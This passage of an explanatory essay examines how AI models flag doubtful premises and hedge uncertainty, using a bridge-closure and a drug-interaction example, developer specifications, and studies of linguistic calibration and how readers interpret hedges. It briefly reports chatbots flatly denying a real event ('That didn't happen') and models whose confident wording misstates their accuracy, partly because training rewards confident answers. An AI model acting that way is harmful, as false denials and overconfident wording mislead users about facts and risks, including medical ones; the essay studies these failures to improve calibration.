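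| High (60%) | "I think these two medicines probably interact, though I can't confirm it. If you haven't taken them together yet, wait until a pharmacist or doctor has checked. If you have taken both and feel unwell, get medical help now. Don't stop a prescribed medicine without asking, because that can be dangerous too." |

The reply at 1% is still conditional, but the user has to do something to meet the condition. Being sure that the tablets don't interact isn't enough, so the reply avoids the main weakness of "if they don't interact". At this level of doubt, a model that can supply the usual interval could add it after the condition.

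The replies at 5% and 60% give much the same advice but state very different beliefs. If the model puts the chance of an interaction at 5%, it shouldn't suggest that the medicines probably interact to make the warning more effective. At 60%, it can say that they probably interact, but not that they do. Both replies also warn the user not to stop taking a prescribed medicine.

### Answering first or flagging first

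There is a good case for answering first and then flagging the doubt. Most premises are true, so most users get what they asked for without first reading an objection. The doubt is also easier to follow once the user has seen the answer and knows which part depends on the premise.

However, any direct answer to the bridge question implies that the closure happened, so a flag placed after it has to retract that. A user who reads only the first line won't see the flag. The model may not even write it, because it produces text in order and a sentence doubting the closure would contradict the explanation before it. When Ahn and colleagues trained a model to decide whether to diagnose a question before answering it, it detected far more flaws. Their result supports deciding early whether to flag a premise, but not necessarily putting the flag first, since a model that reasons before it replies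 can decide to include a flag and still place it after the answer.

OpenAI reported in February 2026 that an update to GPT-5.2 Instant made it more reliable at putting the most important information first. A model can identify that information by considering what would happen if the user read only the opening sentence. In the bridge example, at 45% suspicion, the user would get a plausible reason for a closure that may not have happened, which is a small harm. In the tablets example, they would get an interval without the warning, so the warning has to come first. At 80% suspicion, the doubt about the bridge should also come first, because it is more important than any explanation. At moderate levels of suspicion, a conditional answer largely avoids the choice of what to put first, because the condition and the answer share a sentence.

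### What developers prescribe

Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 gives the end of June 2026 as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge. Under this prompt, Claude "neither confirms nor denies" claims about later events that it can't verify without search. If a user asks who holds an office, Claude gives its latest information, notes that it may be out of date, and suggests a web search.

If a model with this rule but no search tool had been asked about Maduro's capture, it would have said that it couldn't tell whether the capture had happened, that Maduro was president when its information ended, and that a news search would answer the question. That reply contains everything a useful flag needs and is far better than ChatGPT's "That didn't happen".

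Anthropic has also given a model the facts about one event, in a passage of Claude Opus 5's system prompt quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models. After Opus 5's training data ended, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended access three days later to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. In the passage, Anthropic lists these dates, states that the notice is Claude's only source for them, and instructs Claude to confirm the suspension rather than deny it. Anthropic also links to its statement and tells Claude to look for newer information when it can search.

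Such a notice works well for events that a developer can predict people will ask about. It can't help with unexpected events, and no developer will write one about something as minor as a small town's bridge.

The neutral rule doesn't cover the bridge or the tablets either, because it applies only to events after June 2026. The prompt's rule on unverifiable facts comes closer. Claude would have to admit that it can't verify that county finances caused the closure, but it could leave the closure itself unquestioned because the user supplied it. Anthropic does have Claude check one common presupposition, that the user has attached a file. When a message implies this, Claude has to look for the file because people forget to upload them.

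In August 2026, OpenAI updated the Model Spec to clarify how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to the release notes. The bridge closure is unsupported but may be true, so a model would be wrong to correct it as if it were false.

In OpenAI's Model Spec, a rule's rank determines what can override it. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the principles of the February 2025 version by level of authority. "Express uncertainty" and the principle of stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions were guidelines, while "Do not lie" was a higher-ranking, user-level rule. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI explained that context alone can override a guideline, but only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default.

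If expressing uncertainty still had the lower rank, a user who wrote "just the number, please" might unintentionally stop the model from giving its caveat. Losing the caveat would be risky for the tablets, though fine for the bridge. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats truthfulness as a user-level default, so that it doesn't change unless someone asks. Expressing a doubt that could affect someone's health should be protected in the same way.

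OpenAI revised its Model Spec again on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* described a reorganisation around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The revision also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style.

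A model with a value this general must not hide a serious doubt, but the value doesn't help it choose between a conditional answer and an opening warning. In March 2026, OpenAI named communicating uncertainty well among the skills that explicit rules may never fully capture. That is reasonable, but it leaves much of the teaching to examples, which OpenAI wanted to be hard cases near a decision boundary. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't show what to do in difficult cases. For suspected premises, a useful example would compare two questions whose premises are equally doubtful but whose stakes are very different.

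Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the new version about users who might regret a decision, such as sending an angry email. According to the passage, the model can raise considerations they have overlooked, but it should not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as their decision. Applied to premises, this favours telling the user about the doubt and letting them choose whether to rely on the claim, rather than quietly answering a corrected version of the question.

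These documents describe how developers want their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because training lags behind the text.

### Testing the neutral rule

The main strength of the "neither confirms nor denies" rule is that the model doesn't have to judge how likely a piece of news is. Models judge this badly when they consider only how surprising the news would be and ignore the fact that someone is asking about it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an event had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening last week. If it happened, 1 user in 1,000 would ask about it, and if it didn't, only 1 in 10 million would. The question is then 10,000 times as likely if the event is real, which brings the odds to about even, so neutrality is the right response even though the event would have seemed very improbable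 a week earlier.

But a model that applies the rule literally can treat absurd claims like plausible ones. Suppose a user asks why the Moon left its orbit last week. The chance that this happened was perhaps one in a trillion beforehand, and the same adjustment raises it only to one in 100 million, yet the model would reply that it could neither confirm nor deny it. That reply would be silly for most users, but it could harm someone who is losing touch with reality. Anthropic separately tells Claude not to reinforce the beliefs of users who show signs of psychosis, so Claude can't apply the neutral rule literally to every recent claim.

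An exception for claims that seem absurd would bring back the original problem, because two chatbots treated Maduro's capture as absurd. A safer exception would cover only claims that no event since the cutoff could realistically have made true. That would include the Moon's departure but not the capture of a president. For surprising but possible news, the model can still tell the user that it would be a big change from the situation in its training data.

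A model can also start neutrally and then treat the premise as true. The answer "I can't confirm that the minister resigned, but it was probably over the budget" does this by giving a reason for a resignation that may not have happened. To stay neutral, the model has to make the explanation conditional, as in "If the minister did resign, the budget dispute is one possible reason."

The rule gives the least guidance when the user has to act at once. Suppose someone writes that the manufacturer recalled their car last week because of faulty brakes, and asks whether they can drive to work. The reply "I can't confirm or deny the recall" is accurate but doesn't help them decide. The model should advise them not to drive until they have checked the car on the manufacturer's recall page or called a dealer, which would delay them by part of a morning if there was no recall. The rule allows this advice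 because recommending a precaution doesn't confirm the recall.

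## Whether hedges convey the right degree of doubt

A reply can mention a doubt and still leave the user with too much or too little of it. Suppose a model estimates a 5% chance that the two tablets interact and writes that they "may interact". "May" is a *hedge*, a word or phrase that signals less than full confidence. The model might have used the same word for a 40% chance. The user may take it to mean one chance in three, or dismiss it as a standard disclaimer. Even a user who understands the warning correctly may still take both tablets.

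A model's doubt can be distorted when the model puts its confidence into words, when the reader interprets those words, or when the reader acts on that interpretation. Most of the research concerns hedges on a model's answer, but a hedge on the answer doesn't express doubt about the premise.

### From confidence to words

*Linguistic calibration* is the match between how confident a model's wording sounds and how often its statements are right. To measure it, researchers have to turn hedges into numbers. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, 2025) had four models write answers at five levels of confidence, then paid people to rate how confident 10,000 of these sentences sounded, from 0 to 100. They used some of the ratings to train a small program to predict how confident a sentence sounds. Its predictions were typically about 7 points away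 from people's average rating, compared with about 14 for GPT-5's.

They used this program to score how confident models' answers to factual questions sounded. They then grouped answers with similar scores and compared each group's average score with the share of its answers that were right. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size. Suppose 60 answers sound 80% confident and half are right, while 40 sound 40% confident and 30% are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22.

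The table gives results on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, with and without an instruction to hedge when uncertain. The AUROC measures how well the wording ranks right answers above wrong ones.

| Model | Calibration error, plain | Calibration error, told to hedge | AUROC, plain | AUROC, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
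| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Without the instruction, the wording of GPT-5 and the large Qwen model was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The instruction helped Claude Sonnet 4 a great deal and GPT-5 hardly at all. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

A large calibration error doesn't show whether a model's confidence or its wording is at fault, because a model that is confident in a wrong answer will sound confident even if its wording matches its confidence perfectly. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, therefore compared hedges with the model's internal confidence instead of with the truth. They estimated internal confidence by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many didn't contradict the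 original. For each hedge, they averaged this figure over all the sentences in which a model used it.

Across 13 models and 11 sets of questions, the averages carried over fairly well to new questions from the same set, with errors of 8 to 16 percentage points. On questions from a different set, the errors rose to between 12 and 29 points, and GPT-5's error rose from 11 to 26. A user who had learned from trivia questions how much to trust a model's "probably" could therefore be badly wrong about how much to trust it on medicines.

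Most models kept their hedges in roughly the same order from one set to another, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation for Qwen3 32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

The social setting also affects how well a model's hedges match its accuracy. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers on how models express uncertainty and tests six commercial models. The test used the same 250 trivia questions while casting the models in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. Calibration changed drastically with the role. In some combinations, confident phrases went with right answers and tentative ones with wrong answers, while in others the pattern was reversed.

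Ulmer and colleagues blame this partly on training. They found that confident phrases outnumbered tentative ones in three of four collections of example conversations used to train models. They also cite evidence that reward models, which score replies during training, give tentative answers lower scores.

A model might also hedge badly because it estimates its own confidence poorly. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) avoided this problem by giving nine models the probabilities to describe. Each simulated forecast was a list of 100 probabilities scattered around a central value, and the model had to choose one of seven phrases to describe it, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". A score of 1 meant that the model used all seven phrases and always gave higher probabilities phrases expressing greater likelihood.

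GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, and its phrases were on average within 8 percentage points of experts' reference values. Seven other models were off by 24 to 41 points on average. Stating the central value outright didn't improve any model's score, so most of them were weak at choosing the words.

The models also had to say how certain each forecast was, which depended on how closely the 100 probabilities agreed. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 on this, or 0.57 when scored by the forecasts' variance, and all the models kept to middling phrases such as "somewhat certain". The test may be too harsh. Even the most scattered forecasts had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so it was reasonable enough to describe them all similarly.

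Still, a suspected premise has both of these properties. A 45% doubt about the bridge based on how towns usually behave is easier to overturn than a 45% doubt that remains after reading two conflicting newspaper reports. "I'm not sure it stayed closed" fits both cases. If the model also gives the reason for its doubt, the reader can tell them apart without a second hedge, which the model would probably choose badly.

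### From words to impression

Readers disagree widely about what hedges mean. Ulmer and colleagues report studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

The probability people read into a hedge also depends on the subject. In one experiment, people took "possible" to mean a higher chance when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. If the same holds for medicines, a user told that the tablets "possibly" interact will infer a higher chance than one told that the bridge "possibly" reopened early. Overestimating the risk of an interaction is the safer error, but the difference means that no fixed table of phrases and percentages will suit both questions.

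Tao and colleagues give the example "I believe the answer is apple", which one person might reasonably rate at 30% confidence and another at 70%. Their data understate such differences because they kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average for each level of confidence. This filter, meant to remove careless answers, left 12,762 of 50,000 ratings.

Percentages avoid some of this vagueness, but people don't agree on what they measure. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence scores. Some thought a score was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.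 The sample is too small to show how common each interpretation is, but someone who thinks "95% confident" means "already checked" has little reason to confirm the answer with a pharmacist.

An average hides how much readers differ in interpreting a hedge, so it is better to describe the hedge by the whole spread of readings. The Beta distribution, a curve over values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β, is a convenient way to do this. Its mean is α / (α + β), and a larger α + β means readers agree more closely.

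Suppose, with invented figures, that people read each of two warnings about the tablets as a 25% chance of an interaction on average. The warnings would then score equally well on a measure based on averages. Readings of the vaguer warning follow Beta(1, 3), and readings of the clearer one follow Beta(5, 15). If users ignore any chance they take to be below 10%, about 27% of them will ignore the vaguer warning but only about 4% will ignore the clearer one.

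### Choosing a hedge by how people read it

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses these distributions to choose a model's hedges. Its method rewrites an answer after the model has produced it.

The method first estimates how confident the answer should sound. In the version that worked best, the model answers the question 20 times, and a program groups the answers by meaning. If 14 of the 20 agree, the starting distribution is Beta(14, 6), with a mean of 0.70.

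Because models often agree with themselves when they are wrong, the method then corrects the mean μ with a formula fitted to questions whose answers are known:

μ′ = σ(w × ln(μ / (1 − μ)) + b),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result back into a probability, and w and b come from the fitting. If w were 1 and b were −1, a mean of 0.70 would become 0.46. The sum α + β stays at 20, so the corrected distribution is about Beta(9.2, 10.8).

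Next, the method searches a list of hedges, each stored with its own Beta distribution. It shortlists the 30 whose means are closest to the target, then picks the five whose whole distributions are most similar. Finally, a language model rewrites the answer with those five as a guide.

This reduced the calibration error of the final wording by 45% to 59% on average, on three sets of questions and five open models. When the correction came from a different set of questions, the reduction ranged from 30% to 62%. The method also did better than simply telling models to hedge.

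However, three small language models read the rewritten answers in place of people. Their scores correlated at about 0.85 with people's average ratings, but their prompt included example human ratings from the same collection by Tao and colleagues that supplied the test. Matching people's averages also doesn't show that the models disagree with one another as much as people do, and the reason for using distributions is to capture that disagreement.

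Yeh and colleagues also propose a measure of how surprised readers should be when they learn whether an answer was right. It is the distance the distribution of readings moves when the outcome is added as one new observation, multiplied by α + β. In their test, wrong answers that clearly sounded confident averaged 2.93, while wrong answers that sounded fairly confident but drew very mixed readings averaged 0.49. A wrong answer can therefore score low because its wording is vague. They intend the measure for diagnosis and not as a training target, which is sensible because a model trained on it could learn to write warnings that readers interpret inconsistently.

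### From impression to action

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its replies began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. Impersonal wording, such as "there is an uncertainty, but...", had a weaker effect. This suggests that a model should write "I'm not sure the bridge stayed closed" rather than "It is unclear whether the bridge stayed closed".

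The strength of a hedge also affects how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable*, a 2024 study of models' reluctance to express uncertainty, found that 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% on "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% on "I am certain it's". The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses for each phrase, so small differences between similar phrases mean little, but the drop from 52% to 4% is large. Since almost nobody relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", that phrase would be too strong a hedge for a 10% doubt.

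*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) found that people overestimated how often models' answers were right, and that longer explanations made them more confident. This suggests that a long explanation can outweigh a hedge in the same reply. When the wording matched the model's own confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

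More recent experiments have found smaller effects, or effects in the wrong direction. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an AI answer. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. The other groups saw uncertainty marked by one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of its reasoning, or shading on individual words.

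Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Scoring the steps left agreement unchanged, but people searched the web for 25% of the questions instead of 34% and followed fewer of the links provided. No version made people's final answers significantly more accurate.

The three versions differed in how they calculated and displayed uncertainty, so the results can't be attributed to its location alone. Still, they suggest that a precise statement of where the doubt lies may lead users to think the model has done the checking for them. This is another reason for a flag about the tablets to send the user to a pharmacist.

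In a much larger experiment by Warren and colleagues, 5,151 people rated a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or a drug dose. People who saw a sign of high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for those who saw a sign of low confidence. After learning that an answer was wrong, people lost more trust in the chatbot if it had sounded confident. Warren and colleagues suggest that sounding too cautious may be safer than sounding too confident. But the participants were judging someone else's conversation and had no decision to make.

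Better-calibrated trust doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes earlier research in which confidence scores improved the calibration of people's trust but not their decisions, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. If 100 users are each accurately warned of a 5% chance that their two tablets are dangerous together, about five of them have a dangerous pair. The warning doesn't identify those five, so it helps mainly by getting people to check.

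It is hard to find out whether hedges convey the right degree of doubt. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that records of real conversations show what users say next but little about what they believe or decide. If a user stops typing after the warning, the record doesn't show whether they called the pharmacist or took both tablets.

### Hedging the answer and hedging the premise

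Suppose again that a model thinks there is a 40% chance that the bridge was never closed for two years and, if it was, a 50% chance that slow repairs were the reason. The answer "repairs" then has a 30% chance of being right.

The model could tell the user, "There's about a 30% chance that repairs were the reason," which is perfectly calibrated. Or it could say, "There's about a 40% chance that the bridge didn't stay closed that long. If it did, there's an even chance that repairs were the reason." The table shows what a user who takes each reply at face value would believe.

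| Possibility | Model's estimate | User's belief after a hedge on the answer | User's belief after a hedge on the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No two-year closure | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Closed for two years because of repairs | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Closed for two years for another reason | 30% | 70% | 30% |

The hedge on the answer gives the user the right degree of doubt about repairs but no doubt that the closure happened. The user takes all of the model's doubt about the premise as a chance that the closure had some other cause, and might spend an afternoon in the archives looking for a lawsuit or a steel shortage.

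Better calibration of the usual kind can't fix this, because it adjusts how strong the hedge is, not which claim it applies to. Yeh and colleagues tell the rewriting model to preserve the answer's meaning and change only its tone. Given "It was repairs that kept the bridge closed", the model would presumably produce something like "It was possibly repairs that kept the bridge closed", which still presupposes that the bridge was closed.

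Small differences in wording decide what a hedge applies to:

| Reply to the bridge question | What the user is likely to doubt |
|---|---|
| "It was probably repairs." | The cause |
| "I'm really not sure, but it may have been repairs." | The cause, more strongly |
| "The bridge may have stayed closed for two years because of repairs." | Probably only the cause |
| "The bridge may not have stayed closed for two years." | The closure |
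| "I'm not sure that it stayed closed for two years, or why it would have." | Both |

Read without the question, the third reply is ambiguous, since "may" could apply to the closure as well as the reason. But someone who asked *why* the bridge stayed closed already assumes that it did, and will apply the doubt to the reason.

In the tablet example, "Four hours is probably enough" makes the user doubt only the number, so they may wait six hours to be safe. "I'm not certain that these two are safe together" is a better hedge because it makes the user question the combination itself, which can prevent harm.

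None of the studies cited here tested how people respond to hedges about their own statements. Villavicencio and colleagues came closest by varying which part of a reply the doubt applied to, but the doubt was always about the AI's own answer. People would probably respond differently to doubt about their own premise.

Someone who asks a question usually has no firm view of the answer, so even a weak hedge can shape what they believe. But they already have a view of the premise, so a user who is sure the closure lasted two years may dismiss "I'm not certain it lasted two years" as the model's ignorance.

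Users might also hear more doubt than the model intended. People often hedge to be polite. Ulmer and colleagues give the example "You might have misunderstood this paragraph", which a listener could easily take to mean "you misunderstood it". A user could likewise take "that may not be right" as a polite way of saying "that is wrong", and give up a true belief.

A hedge on the premise can strengthen the user's belief. A model that has 30% doubt about the closure can honestly say, "The bridge probably did stay closed for two years." But a user who only vaguely remembers the closure may take this as independent confirmation, though the model has only the user's word and a general idea of how towns behave. The model can avoid this by saying, "I have no record of the closure beyond what you've told me."

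An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would give people evidence of varying strength for a premise, such as a diary entry or a half-remembered remark, and have them ask a model a question based on it. The reply would hedge the answer, the premise or neither. The researchers would then ask people separately how likely the premise and the answer were to be true, and record whether they checked a source before acting. Some of the premises would have to be true, to measure how often people give up a correct belief because of a hedge. The results would give a realistic value for e, the share of the harm that a flag prevents, to replace the one assumed in the calculation of when to state a doubt.

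Developers can find misplaced hedges without waiting for that experiment by showing a reply to someone who hasn't seen the question and asking whether the bridge stayed closed for two years. If the reader says yes without hesitation, the model has hedged the wrong thing.
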